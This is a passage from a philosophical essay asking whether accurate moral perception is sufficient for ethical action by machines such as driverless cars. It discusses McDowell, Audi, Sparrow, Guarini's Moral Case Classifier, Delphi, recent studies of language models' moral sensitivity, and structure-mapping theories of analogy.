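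Jonathan Dancy objects that feelings can't give a perception moral content. Adding outrage to the sight of a stabbing, for example, doesn't seem to do so. Audi replies that the moral sense is part of the perception, not added to it, and that the onlooker need not think "this is wrong". Terence Cuneo raises the related worry that people apparently can't see wrongness in the way they see a cup's blackness. Audi thinks the delicacy of an ink drawing is a fairer comparison, because people see it by seeing the lines, although it isn't one of them.

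Pekka Väyrynen objects that moral perception may involve inference. Someone who sees hoodlums setting fire to a cat and sees that it is wrong seems to rely on background beliefs about what makes acts wrong. Audi grants that such beliefs can affect what people perceive, but denies that they must serve as premises. Someone who sees a man go red and start shouting sees that he is furious, and normally doesn't infer the fury from the redness.

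Audi seems to be right here, since even recognising a friend at an airport depends on stored knowledge. But his reply doesn't help the sufficiency thesis much. In another of his examples, someone lights a cigarette near a haystack on which a child is playing, and an onlooker immediately senses the need to intervene. The onlooker has to know that a cigarette can set hay on fire. The step from cigarette to fire is like the step from ball to child. Philosophers can dispute whether that step is perception or quick inference, but either way an engineer would have to give the car the knowledge it depends on.

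Perceiving is also a separate ability from judging. As Lawrence Blum has argued, a person can judge well about every problem they notice and still miss the ones that matter. Audi describes a domineering man who shakes a smaller man's hand hard enough to redden it. An onlooker may realise only later that this was intimidation. The judgement is sound but comes too late to be useful. Cases like this show that acting well requires good perception, which hardly anyone disputes, but they don't show that good perception is enough.

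The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also draws on Blum to criticise Murdoch for writing as though people shape their moral outlook mainly through their own efforts of attention. Much of that outlook comes from stereotypes they absorb without choosing to. Someone who has absorbed a stereotype of black men as threatening may see a threat where there is none, even if they would reject the stereotype when asked.

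Trained networks are at least as vulnerable to this problem. Suppose M had labelled videos of D early in the marriage, and engineers had trained a classifier on her labels. It might have learned to call D "vulgar" with 99% accuracy, measured against M's labels. That score would not have revealed M's snobbery, which she discovered by doubting the labels.

### From seeing to acting

The most contested premise is the fourth, that seeing what a situation requires fully explains doing it. Weakness of will looks like a simple counterexample. Two drivers see an injured stranger beside the road, and both see that they ought to stop. One stops, but the other has an appointment and drives on. If they saw the same thing, something besides seeing must explain the difference.

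McDowell replies, following Aristotle, that the two drivers didn't quite see the same thing. The wish to be on time clouded the second driver's view of the stranger's need. For the first driver, as for any virtuous person in that situation, the injury "silenced" the appointment, making it no reason at all to drive on rather than a reason that was outweighed. McDowell makes the same claim about courage. When courage requires standing firm, a truly brave person doesn't treat the danger as a reason to run, and someone who has to overcome the urge to run has only self-control.

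In a note, McDowell considers a weaker position, on which virtue is the sensitivity plus the absence of anything that stops a person acting on it. This fits ordinary experience better, since people often say they knew exactly what they ought to do and didn't do it. But it would make seeing only part of virtue, and McDowell rejects it. On the stronger view, a distracting desire prevents the person from seeing properly. McDowell accepts that people can act against their own better judgement even when it is unclouded, but holds that such judgement isn't the kind of seeing that virtue involves. This protects the fourth premise, but if seeing fully includes being moved, it is nearly trivial that everyone who sees fully is moved.

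Silencing is also hard to apply to small risks. A child in the road may well silence a passenger's hurry, but a one-in-a-million chance of a child behind a van can't, because then cars could never pass vans. McDowell gives a partial answer, again in a note, that the seriousness of a risk, compared with the purpose of running it, helps determine what virtue requires before anything is silenced. But then this comparison is a large part of seeing rightly, and it's the part engineers find difficult.

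The amoralist, who understands moral ideas perfectly well but doesn't care about them, is a harder case. Julius King, a character in one of Murdoch's novels, is close to this type. He is very perceptive about other people's vanity and uses what he sees to manipulate and harm them. Kieran Setiya answers on Murdoch's behalf that there are two ways of knowing what a moral word means. Someone can apply "cruel" correctly and still lack the deeper understanding that would give them a reason to stop. In *Murdoch on the Sovereignty of Good*, Setiya traces this to a general theory that ties having a concept to the norms of good reasoning, including reasoning about what to do. *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation* (Denham 2011) also examines Murdoch's claim that a person must be morally responsive to perceive moral matters accurately.

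Julius can predict what will hurt people well enough to hurt them, so he isn't short of facts about them, though perhaps he does lack some deep understanding. If a machine were like Julius, more accurate perception would make it more dangerous.

An older objection holds that perception only shows how things are, and that nobody acts without a desire as well. McDowell replies with the example of someone who misses a party to comfort a friend. He concedes, for the sake of argument, that knowing the friend is in trouble might not move someone who lacked a concern for friends. But people have many concerns, and he argues that having this one doesn't explain why the person acted on it rather than on another. The person did so because they saw the friend's trouble as the fact that mattered. The objector might say that this way of seeing is a neutral perception plus a desire. McDowell answers that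 the only desire broad enough would be the person's whole conception of how to live, which nobody can spell out separately from how the person sees particular cases.

Audi also believes in moral perception but doesn't claim that it guarantees action. In the parable of the Good Samaritan, a priest and a Levite walk past a wounded man. Audi says that they either lacked moral perception or had it but responded to some contrary motive.

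### What carries over to machines

McDowell concedes that knowing a friend is in trouble and would welcome comfort might not move anyone who lacked some concern. A machine's label such as "person" conveys far less, so it certainly wouldn't move anyone without concern either. *Perception as Input and as Reason for Action* (2020) notes that the kind of perception McDowell thinks sufficient takes in the morally right act as well as the facts of the situation.

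A classifier outputs probabilities but has no motive, and something else determines what happens next. The same person detector could make a car brake, guide a delivery robot to its drop-off point, or help an armed drone aim. It might be equally accurate in all three machines, but their designers would have decided what it was for.

According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, McDowell criticizes a "blueprint" view of moral thinking, on which people first form a correct picture of the goal and then find the best means to it. In McDowell's view, there is no correct idea of living well apart from the ability to read situations correctly. For many machines, however, the blueprint view is accurate. Engineers write down an objective, such as a set of penalties for errors, and can replace it without changing the perception system. Chan and colleagues, for example, swapped an "altruistic" cost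 matrix for an "egoistic" one and left the trained network unchanged.

A defender of sufficiency could point to networks trained to turn camera images directly into steering and braking. When such a network slows for a ball, it may contain no separate objective that anyone could remove. It would be somewhat like the brain as Churchland describes it, in which trained connections link recognition directly to action. It also seems unfair to fault the network for getting its values from outside, since children get theirs largely from their upbringing.

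This reply shows that a machine might act well without explicit rules or anything like a human desire. But somebody still chose the driving examples, or the score that training maximised. Engineers could train one network on careful drivers and another on impatient ones. Both might detect the ball equally well, but only the first would slow down. Their perception would be equally accurate, so accuracy can't explain why only the first acts well.

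### Whether machines can be moral at all

Some philosophers think that no training could make a machine moral. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors stop treatment, the father will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they do everything they can to save him, he will probably live for another decade in worse health. Adam consults a phone app that reproduces, with great accuracy, the advice a panel of ethicists would give, then follows that advice and sleeps soundly.

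Sparrow finds this shallow, and many readers probably will too. Using an app to work out a mortgage, or taking a mechanic's word about an engine, wouldn't be shallow, because it doesn't matter who does that reasoning. But a moral decision belongs to a particular person. Adam can't hand it over, and if he later feels remorse, it will be about what he did, not about the app's calculations.

The argument against moral machines follows from this. Moral advice gets some of its weight from the life of the person who gives it, and a machine hasn't led a life of that kind. A moral decision also has to be a decision *for* whoever makes it, and that someone must be able to feel remorse over it. Sparrow doubts that machines could ever feel remorse, partly because they lack faces and bodies expressive enough for others to tell real remorse from an imitation. So human beings do whatever ethical reasoning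 goes into a driverless car.

One reply is that this argument is about moral agents, while the sufficiency thesis is mainly about actions. Sparrow accepts that a machine's choices can have better or worse consequences and can show people more or less respect. Good consequences and respect are nearly all a pedestrian needs from a car. A car that slows for a ball isn't offering anyone advice, and the child behind the van is just as safe if the car can't feel remorse. The same reply applies to Adam's app. If the panel's advice was right, Adam did the right thing, although he came to it in a shallow way.

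McDowell would side with Sparrow on agency. He writes that a lioness defending her cubs is courageous only in a loose sense, because she acts from instinct and not because she sees that the situation requires it. A car that reliably brakes for children may be kind only in that sense. Churchland, by contrast, attributes moral perception, and even a kind of justice, to animals without language. This disagreement is about agency and does not affect how well the lioness protects her cubs.

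Sparrow's practical conclusion holds despite the reply. If a machine will face ethical questions that its designers and users can't anticipate, they are still responsible for whatever it does. When the stakes are high enough, this can be a strong reason not to use it.

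## Networks trained to judge whole situations

The classifiers described so far label objects, and a label such as "person" does not determine what to do about the person. A defender of the sufficiency thesis could suggest training a network to assess a whole situation, including what someone is about to do, and label the act "permissible" or "impermissible". Accurate classification would then provide the moral verdict. A car could use the network to classify each possible manoeuvre and discard those labelled impermissible. Researchers have been training classifiers of roughly this kind for well over a decade, though mostly on situations that someone has already described in words.

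### The Moral Case Classifier

The philosopher Marcello Guarini described a very small network of this kind, the Moral Case Classifier, in 2013. In every case it judges, one of two people, Jack or Jill, kills the other or allows the other to die. Further phrases add motives, such as revenge, and consequences, such as saving many innocent lives. Each of the two people, two actions, six motives and eight consequences has its own pattern of numbers across eight input units.

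The network takes in a case one phrase at a time:

1. The pattern for "Jill" enters the input units and passes through weighted connections to 24 hidden units, a middle layer like the one in Churchland's face network.
2. The network copies the values of the hidden units to 24 context units, which serve as a short-term memory.
3. The pattern for "kills" enters, and the hidden units combine it with the values in the context units.
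4. This repeats until the last phrase. The hidden units then represent the whole case, and a single output unit gives the verdict. The target is 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones.

The loop through the context units makes this network recurrent, so the same phrase can have a different effect depending on what came before it.

Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. Earlier work had compared keeping the target at zero until the case was complete with subcase training, in which the network had to classify the case while its phrases were still arriving. Subcase training was always faster, and it worked for some networks that the first method couldn't train, probably because it gave them useful feedback along the way. Guarini's aim was to study how similarity between cases works in moral thinking, not to defend the verdicts in the training set.

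### Likeness as a by-product

As in Churchland's face network, the values of the hidden units place each case in a similarity space, here with 24 dimensions. After training, the permissible and impermissible cases separated neatly along the direction in which the cases varied most. The network learned this arrangement even though its training data recorded only whether each case was permissible, not which cases resembled each other. Guarini compares this with how children learn to recognise similarities without adults explaining in great detail what is similar to what.

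A network trained only to give verdicts developed a simple model of which cases are alike. This gives some support to the sufficiency thesis, or at least to the idea that engineers needn't build in a model of how situations are related.

The space also had some moral structure. Killing, acting out of revenge and causing many innocents to suffer each moved a case towards the impermissible side. Self-defence, escaping an imposed burden and relieving extreme suffering moved it the other way. Guarini therefore interprets the features as contributory reasons, which count for or against an act and can be outweighed by others. (The paper uses this in a long dispute about whether moral reasoning needs rules.)

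One odd result involves a thought experiment by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In it, you wake up to find that kidnappers have connected you to a famous violinist, who will die unless your kidneys filter his blood for nine months. Thomson compared this with pregnancy after rape, since in both cases force has made one life dependent on another. The comparison suggests that if you may disconnect yourself from the violinist, abortion is also permissible after rape. Some critics reply that disconnecting yourself only allows the violinist to die, whereas abortion is killing.

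Guarini's training set followed the critics in labeling it permissible to allow someone to die to escape an imposed burden, but impermissible to kill someone to escape it. Each type had four training cases and 33 test cases, and the network classified all of them in line with that distinction. But when Guarini examined one of the killing cases in the similarity space, it was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones.

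"Closer" here refers to Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the middle of a cluster while allowing for how spread out the cluster is:

*Mahalanobis distance = √[(x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)]*

Here *x* is the position of the case, *m* is the average position of the cluster, and *S* is the cluster's covariance matrix, which describes how widely the cluster spreads along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. With only one dimension, the formula reduces to the ordinary distance divided by the standard deviation. Suppose a case is 6 units from the average permissible case and 4 units from the average impermissible one, so that by ordinary distance it is closer to the impermissible cases. If the permissible cases have a standard deviation of 3 and the impermissible ones 1, the Mahalanobis distances are 2 and 4, and by that measure the case is closer to the permissible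 cases.

To explain the odd result, Guarini tested parts of the case separately. The network labelled "Jack kills Jill" impermissible, although it had no direct training on cases like that. When Guarini replaced the action with a meaningless pattern, so that Jill did something unspecified to Jack and escaped an imposed burden, the network labelled the case permissible. So killing apparently counted against an act and escaping a burden counted in favour. According to Guarini, the network weighs the two features twice. In the connections leading to the hidden units, escaping the burden outweighs killing, which puts the case near the permissible ones. In the connections from the hidden units to the output, killing outweighs escaping the burden, so the network labels the case impermissible.

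This is plausible, but the finding depends on the distance measure used. Mahalanobis distance to a cluster is smaller when the cluster is more spread out, so if the permissible cases were more varied, that alone could explain some of the result. Guarini chose the measure because it suits many shapes of data, and accepts that a better one might change which cases count as similar.

If the result is right, a network's verdicts can conflict with its measure of how similar cases are. People sometimes have the same conflict. Someone may think that disconnecting from the violinist is fine and that abortion after rape is wrong, notice that the cases seem alike, and start to question one of the verdicts. The Moral Case Classifier can't do this. As Guarini says, it only classifies, and some other process would have to notice the conflict and reason about it.

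### Features supplied by hand

Guarini acknowledges that the network was given the features it was supposed to use. One of its input patterns represented Jill acting in self-defence, so the network did not have to work this out from a messy scene.

Guarini compares a case in which Jack rapes Jill with one in which Huey enslaves Dewy. The two descriptions have no feature in common, so a network trained to judge whole situations has no basis for treating them as alike. A person might see that both are serious violations of autonomy, the ability to live a self-directed life, although neither description mentions autonomy.

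A second system could infer the missing feature and add it to the description. But this would help only if the classifier had already trained on cases that involved autonomy. Otherwise it would need retraining, perhaps on new descriptions of every old case, whereas a person who learns the concept of autonomy may suddenly see many familiar cases differently. Guarini suggests that a few extra training cases might be enough, but stresses that this is uncertain. Influence may also run both ways, so that how someone classifies a case affects whether they think autonomy is at stake.

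The same problem would arise with the earlier example of the ball and the kite. Descriptions of the two would share little on the surface, and neither would mention a child. If an engineer adds the phrase "a child may follow" to both, a very small network could learn to label driving on at 40 km/h as impermissible. But by then the engineer has done most of the work. (Whether distances in a space can represent relations within a case, such as who is chasing what, is a separate question.)

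In *Artificial Moral Cognition*, Howard and Muntean later took up Guarini's general approach and argued that artificial moral agents should learn patterns from data about human behaviour instead of following rules. They noted that designers had rarely put the idea into practice. It soon became more common, mainly because of language models.

### What context added: Moral Stories and Delphi

A language model learns associations from its training text, so it may connect slavery with autonomy without anyone supplying the link. In 2020 the main question was whether such models could use the circumstances of an act to judge it. For *Moral Stories* (2020), Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write 12,000 seven-sentence stories. Each contains a norm, a situation, a person's intention, a moral and an immoral act that would each fulfil the intention, and the likely consequence of each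 act. In one story the norm is to keep pets on a leash, and James wants to tire out his energetic border collie. He can walk her on the leash for an hour or let her run free, in which case she jumps on a pedestrian.

The researchers trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to label each act as moral or immoral, and varied how much of the story the model received. They also built three difficult test sets. One had unusual norms, one had few words that would give the answer away, and one had moral and immoral acts with very similar wording.

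| What the model received | Unusual norms | Few giveaway words | Similar wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act alone | 84% | 79% | 80% |
| The act and the norm | 92% | 88% | 87% |
| The act, norm, situation and intention | 93% | 92% | 90% |
| All of these and the consequence | 99% | 99% | 99% |

Context clearly helped, and the norm helped most. The 99% accuracy is much less impressive than it looks, because the crowdworkers had usually given moral acts happy endings and immoral acts unhappy ones, so the model could get the answer from the mood of the last sentence. That sentence describes what happened after the act, which a person deciding whether to unclip the leash doesn't yet know.

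Coming up with an act was also harder than labelling one. Emelin and colleagues asked a model to write an act that achieved the goal while following or breaking the norm, as instructed. Human raters gave it 66% for handling the norm correctly, and combining several models in sequence raised this to 89%. A car that used a moral classifier to vet its manoeuvres would need another component to propose good ones.

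*Moral Stories* became part of the training data for Delphi, a model built to predict people's moral judgements of everyday situations (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Delphi started from a large language model with extra training in common-sense questions and then learned from 1.7 million judgements by crowdworkers. On examples it hadn't seen, it gave the same judgement as the crowdworkers 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3.

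Delphi's best-known successes involved small changes of context. It judged killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. The last two differ by one word, so Delphi was doing more than reacting to the mention of a child. It also judged throwing a ball okay, throwing a metal ball dangerous, and throwing a meatball rude. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that examples with added context, such as "speaking loudly in a library", were especially useful in training. A mixed set that included them gave 89.7% accuracy, against 87.1% for a set seven times larger that contained only simple acts like "speaking".

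Much of Delphi's lead over general models probably came from learning how these crowdworkers answered. GPT-3 rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when the researchers included some examples in the prompt, and GPT-4 scored 79.5% without any. The crowdworkers were mostly white, educated Americans, and Delphi's 92.8% measures agreement with them, not whether they were right.

The public soon found cases the test set hadn't covered. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi judged it reasonable to spend $15 on Christmas presents for one's children, okay to spend $15,000 or $15 million, and wasteful to spend $15 billion. Visitors also got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements, and its developers added a disclaimer within days.

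Delphi's developers also admitted that it struggled to judge some unlawful acts, a weakness that matters for driving. In a passage quoted by Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, they give the example of running a red light, which they say being in a hurry should never make acceptable. A medical emergency might make it acceptable. Delphi's main strength was its sensitivity to context, but a system can be sensitive to the wrong context, and an average accuracy figure won't show this.

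Adding pictures made the task harder. Roger, Aïmeur and Rish (2023), in *Towards Ethical Multimodal Systems*, collected 789 pairs of an image and a question, each with a machine-written answer, and had volunteers vote on whether the answer was ethical. An existing text classifier, which didn't see the images, matched the most common vote 52% of the time. A small network the team trained on both text and images reached 55%. Always guessing "unethical" would have scored about 49%. The models were weak and 41% of the items had only one vote, so the results are weak evidence about current systems, but they do show how much early moral classifiers depended on having the situation described in words.

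### Finding the relevant features unaided

Describing a situation in words can also reveal much of the answer. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) points out that the short stories in ethics tests usually leave out details that don't matter, such as the weather and the furniture. They often describe the remaining details with words like "steal" or "lie", which indicate what is at stake. This is a milder form of the help that Guarini gave the Moral Case Classifier.

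The researchers gave six language models and a group of laypeople 12 published stories and asked them to list the morally relevant features, weight them, explain why they mattered, reach a verdict, and name any further information they would want. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs, without an answer key. No model did significantly worse than the laypeople on any task, and four of the six did better at identifying the relevant features.

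In a second experiment, the researchers used 12 new stories, removed the morally loaded language and buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. This time none of the models beat the laypeople at identifying features, and three did significantly worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest drop. Its coefficients imply that assessors would have preferred its list of features to the human one about 53% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second. The models still did about as well as people at explaining why features mattered and at reaching clear conclusions. Professional philosophers, who took part only in the second experiment, did no better than the laypeople on any task.

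The drop is real but modest and has more than one possible cause. The second set of stories was new as well as noisy, so models could no longer benefit from having seen them in training. The human answers were also better than average, since the researchers had picked the best of several for each story. Still, a model that reasons well about the features it has but misses some relevant ones is like the person Blum described, who judges well about every problem they notice.

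Some of the same researchers have since reached a more optimistic conclusion about newer models. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to analyse 1,000 short cases, both with and without distractions such as an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or an old chat history. A morally sensitive model should list the same features either way. Another program scored how similar the lists were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. On average, lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model, while lists for the same case with and without distractions scored between 0.80 and 0.86. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the features were about.

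This is encouraging, though it doesn't quite overturn the earlier result. As the researchers note, a model that gave the same vague answer to every version of a case would be perfectly stable but not at all sensitive. They also used a dictionary of moral words to select the cases, favouring those with the clearest moral vocabulary, whereas the 2025 experiment had removed such vocabulary. So the newer study shows that current models can ignore distractions, but not that they find relevant features when no word marks them as relevant, and on a street nothing marks them.

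Zhu and Lazar (2026) offer a different defense of the models in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*. An earlier test, MoReBench, had scored models' essays on moral dilemmas against checklists written by professional philosophers, and strong models covered only about 60 to 75% of the points. Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write checklists too, as the philosophers had, and those from three leading models covered 83.6 to 89.0% of the philosophers' points.

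The comparison is fairer than the original, but much weaker models also did well, including one with only about 3 billion parameters that covered 81.2%. This suggests that listing many standard considerations is fairly easy, and a model can produce a long list without recognizing which items matter in the case at hand. Similarly, a car that listed every possible hazard on every street could still be unable to tell which ones required braking. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could do well on their test and still fail where it has to discern for itself what matters.

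They also cite two less favourable results. In one, vision-language models watching first-person video were far worse than people at understanding which social norms applied. In the other, from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), emotional but irrelevant context changed models' moral judgements by more than 30%. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues reused that study's distracting stories and found that lists of features stayed stable. The two findings about distraction could both be true, because the models and tests differed, and a distraction might also leave the list of features unchanged while changing how much weight each one gets. The distractor study also cautions that what counts as morally irrelevant is subjective and depends on the context.

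### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Even a model that passed all of these tests might have learned only what good moral reasoning sounds like. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls this the facsimile problem, a term from Haas and colleagues, who distinguish moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them for morally appropriate reasons). *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that current models' failures are a reason not to credit them with robust competence, even if their answers are often acceptable.

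Although the sufficiency thesis is about action, the reasons behind a car's behaviour also matter, because nobody can test a car in every situation and those reasons help to predict what it will do in new ones. A classifier that had learned to label driving on as impermissible whenever the word "child" appeared would pass many tests but fail in the parked van case.

### What people would do and what the model would do

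*Moral Stories* and Delphi combined a judgement about an act with knowledge of what people expect. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (April 2026) separated the two. In each of its scenarios, someone witnesses a crime. The researchers varied the crime from minor to critical and the culprit from a stranger to a member of the witness's family. They asked six models whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would. Different crimes and wordings brought the total to 1,296 prompts.

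The models had clearly learned something about human relationships. They predicted that people would report a stranger much more readily than a friend or relative, and that those who stayed silent would do so out of loyalty. Overall, they predicted reporting about half the time. But when asked whether reporting is right, they answered yes more than 90% of the time on average, and their answers about what they would do themselves were almost the same. In one example where the burglar is the witness's best friend, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting him was right but that people wouldn't do it.

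The predictions roughly matched four annotators' judgements on 80 of the scenarios, but the study didn't measure what real witnesses do. The six models were also fairly old, and the only dilemma was whether to report a crime, where the approved answer is usually obvious.

The researchers regard the gap between the models' predictions and decisions as a weakness, because advice that ignores loyalty may seem insensitive, especially in cultures that give more weight to family duties. That may be true of advice about relatives, but in general a decision shouldn't simply follow a prediction of what most people would do. A driverless car needs to know that many drivers speed past parked vans so that it can predict their movements, but this is no reason for it to speed too.

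More important for the sufficiency thesis, the same model could give two different answers to the same description of a situation. Its knowledge of how people behave didn't determine which answer it would act on, but its training may have. Across versions of an open model given different kinds of later training, the gap between "should" and "would" varied with the training and with the model's size.

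The models also only answered questions about what they would do, such as "Do you report it?", and took no action. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues warn against inferring good conduct in practice from good analysis of written cases. A car's moral classifier could correctly label driving on at 40 km/h as impermissible, and the car would still hit the child if its planner gave that label too little weight.

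## Likeness between cases: analogy, precedent and consistency

Suppose a car slows for a ball on Monday and drives past one at full speed on Tuesday, on the same street and in the same conditions. Even someone with no opinion about balls would suspect that one of the two responses was a mistake. This suspicion leads to an argument against the sufficiency thesis:

1. An ethical agent treats like cases alike.
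2. Likeness is a relation between cases, so nobody can find it by looking at one case, however closely.
3. So an agent that handles each scene alone can treat like cases alike, and therefore act rightly, only by luck.

Perception in the narrow sense covers only the present scene, so a car that had only accurate perception would be an agent of this kind.

### Whether an agent has to compare

The first premise has to be about cases that are alike in morally relevant respects, since no two streets are identical and the colour of a van shouldn't matter. On this reading the premise is hard to deny, because if driving on was wrong yesterday and is fine today, something relevant must have changed.

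But the premise is weaker than it seems. A car that never slowed for anybody would treat like cases alike. The premise also concerns what is permissible, and some situations permit more than one choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* describes a student in occupied Paris who asked Jean-Paul Sartre whether to stay with his mother, who would otherwise be alone, or leave to join the Free French. Two students in this position could arguably choose differently without either doing wrong. Repeating a past mistake only for the sake of consistency is also another mistake. Courts sometimes follow a doubtful precedent because people have made plans that rely on it, but there is no such reason for a car that has hit a cyclist to act the same way again.

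The second premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A thermostat set to 19 degrees responds the same way to similar evenings without comparing them. Any program that applies one fixed calculation to every input will give identical outputs for identical inputs, and not by luck. A defender of sufficiency can therefore reply that a trained classifier treats like cases alike without representing their likeness. Guarini's small network even arranged its cases by likeness, although its training didn't specify which cases were alike.

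This reply defeats the argument as stated, but the guarantee covers only identical inputs, and a car on a real street never receives the same input twice. For all other inputs, consistency depends on whether the network learned to respond only to the relevant features. Irrelevant emotional context led the language models described earlier to make different moral judgements about like cases.

A classifier can't detect such conflicts itself, so some other process would have to check for them. In a companion paper, *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (2013), Guarini argues that likeness can support consistency only locally, because checking all cases together would take too much computation. The 326 cases in Guarini's training and test sets form 52,975 pairs and far more groups of three or more.

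A weaker conclusion seems right: acting well across many situations depends on someone or something having compared them. The comparison could happen during training, when each case adjusts weights that all the cases share, or when engineers test the finished car. The car may need to make some comparisons itself on the road if it meets a situation that neither training nor testing covered.

### Matching relations

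People often handle an unfamiliar case by finding an analogy. According to structure mapping, a theory the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983, an analogy matches the relations within two cases more than their surface features. Gentner and Markman (1997) give the example of the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who wanted to know how the sun could move the planets across empty space. Kepler pointed out that light passes undetected from its source to whatever it illuminates, and suggested that the sun's power over the planets might do the same. The analogy relies on this shared relation, so the planets don't need to look like the things that light illuminates.

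The theory requires that each element of one case match at most one element of the other, and that when two relations match, the things they relate match too. In the analogy "1 is to 3 as 3 is to 9", people pair 1 with 3 and 3 with 9 because this preserves the ratio, even though the two 3s are identical. People also prefer to match connected systems of relations, especially causal ones, over the same number of unconnected relations.

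Gentner and colleagues built a program, the Structure-Mapping Engine, that finds such matches. It first pairs every relation in one case with every identical relation in the other, which usually produces contradictions. It then groups the pairs into clusters that obey the constraints and merges these into one or a few overall interpretations. If something in the first case is connected to the shared structure but missing from the second case, the program outputs it as a candidate inference about the second case.

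Thomson's violinist analogy, which compares being forcibly connected to a sick violinist with pregnancy after rape, fits this pattern well:

| Violinist case | Pregnancy after rape |
|---|---|
| You | The pregnant woman |
| The violinist | The fetus |
| The kidnappers | The rapist |
| Force makes the violinist's life depend on your body | Force makes the fetus's life depend on the woman's body |
| Disconnecting yourself ends the dependence, and the violinist dies | Abortion ends the dependence, and the fetus dies |

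On the surface, the violinist is more like a hospital patient on dialysis, since both are ill and need their blood filtered. But nobody has been forced to keep the hospital patient alive with their own body, so permission to disconnect yourself from the violinist has no bearing on whether you may switch off the dialysis machine.

The candidate inference is that abortion after rape is permissible because disconnecting yourself from the violinist is permissible. Gentner and Markman stress that such inferences are only guesses, which people have to check separately. Kepler, for example, asked whether an eclipse could block the sun's power to move the planets as it blocks light, decided that it couldn't, and concluded that the power wasn't light. Thomson's critics make a similar check when they distinguish killing someone from letting them die. Structure mapping can identify that difference but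 can't settle whether it matters morally.

The theory also explains why, in the earlier example, the ball is more like the kite than the balloon. The ball and the kite share a relation, the chase, which a list of object labels leaves out.

### Whether a distance can capture likeness

Churchland and Guarini measure likeness by how close two points are in a similarity space. In *Similarity is like analogy* (1995), Gentner and Markman reject the assumption that judging similarity requires only measuring mental distance or counting matching features. According to Guarini, they later objected that a single overall distance doesn't capture in what respects two things are alike. Suppose the violinist case is 3 units from both the pregnancy case and the dialysis case. The equal distances don't show that it shares a forced dependence with the first and kidney failure with the second.

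Guarini replies that the overall distance between two cases is only a summary. The network's space has 24 dimensions, and anyone can compare the cases along each of them. The fifth most important direction of variation strongly reflected escape from an imposed burden, and others reflected self-defence. This answers the complaint that the distance does not show in which respects the cases are alike.

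It is less convincing about relations. The network reads its phrases in order, so it could in principle tell "Jack kills Jill" from "Jill kills Jack". But Guarini concedes that it doesn't handle relations between relations, such as one event causing a second that prevents a third, and analogies depend heavily on these. Guarini suggests that such a structure might appear as spaces within spaces and that a similar network might learn it, but doesn't show that one does. Delphi judges killing a bear to save a child differently from killing a bear to please a child, which suggests that larger networks respond to at least some relations of this kind, here the purpose of an act. But the different verdicts could also have come from the words "save" and "please".

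Another objection is that distance is the same in both directions, but analogies often work better in one. Calling a butcher a surgeon is praise, while the reverse is an insult. *Nonintentional Similarity Processing* (Markman and Gentner, 2002) cites experiments indicating that people think of time in terms of space, and that this mapping is asymmetric. In ethics, an argument from the violinist to abortion is different from an argument from abortion to the violinist, and would persuade different people.

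Guarini replies that distance was never meant to explain the direction of arguments between people, who reason from a case they agree on to the one in dispute. Guarini also argues that when one person is reconsidering their own views, a conflict between their verdict on a case and its position in their similarity space may supply the direction. If someone judges abortion after rape impermissible, but it lies closer in that space to cases they judge permissible, such as the violinist, they have some reason to argue from the violinist to abortion. If the two cases' verdicts and positions were swapped, they would have some reason to argue from abortion to the violinist.

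The first reply seems correct, but if it is, distance isn't the whole story. The second is more speculative, and it leaves out how sure the person is of each verdict. Someone who is certain that abortion is wrong may decide that they were mistaken about the violinist. A machine that reasoned by analogy would therefore need a record of which past verdicts were secure, and positions in a space don't provide one.

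### Programs that compare cases

*Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) describes a program that compares pairs of dilemmas about telling the truth. McLaren and Ashley drew on casuistry, an approach in medical ethics that compares a hard case with paradigm cases in which the right answer is clear.

In one pair, a young lawyer called Victor wonders whether to tell a client that he has never handled the complex transaction the client needs. Terry, who coaches a children's baseball team, discovers halfway through the season that the star player is three months over the age limit. Truth-Teller works in four phases:

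1. It aligns the reasons in the two cases. Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience, and the players on other teams have a claim to a game that follows the rules. The program's hierarchy of reasons places both under fairness, so it pairs them. Terry's reason to set children an example of honesty has no partner.
2. It qualifies each reason by features such as trust, duty and unselfishness. A client relies on a lawyer more than opposing players rely on a coach, so fairness is a stronger reason in Victor's case.
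3. It selects the similarities and differences that are worth presenting.
4. It writes them up in English.

The resulting text gave reasons on both sides. Victor had the stronger case for honesty because of the client's trust, but Terry's was stronger in other ways because children were watching, the team probably had little to gain from silence, and his reasons were entirely unselfish. When the program compared Victor with Josh, whom a murderer asks for a neighbour's address, it reported that the dilemmas were hard to compare because a life was at stake in Josh's.

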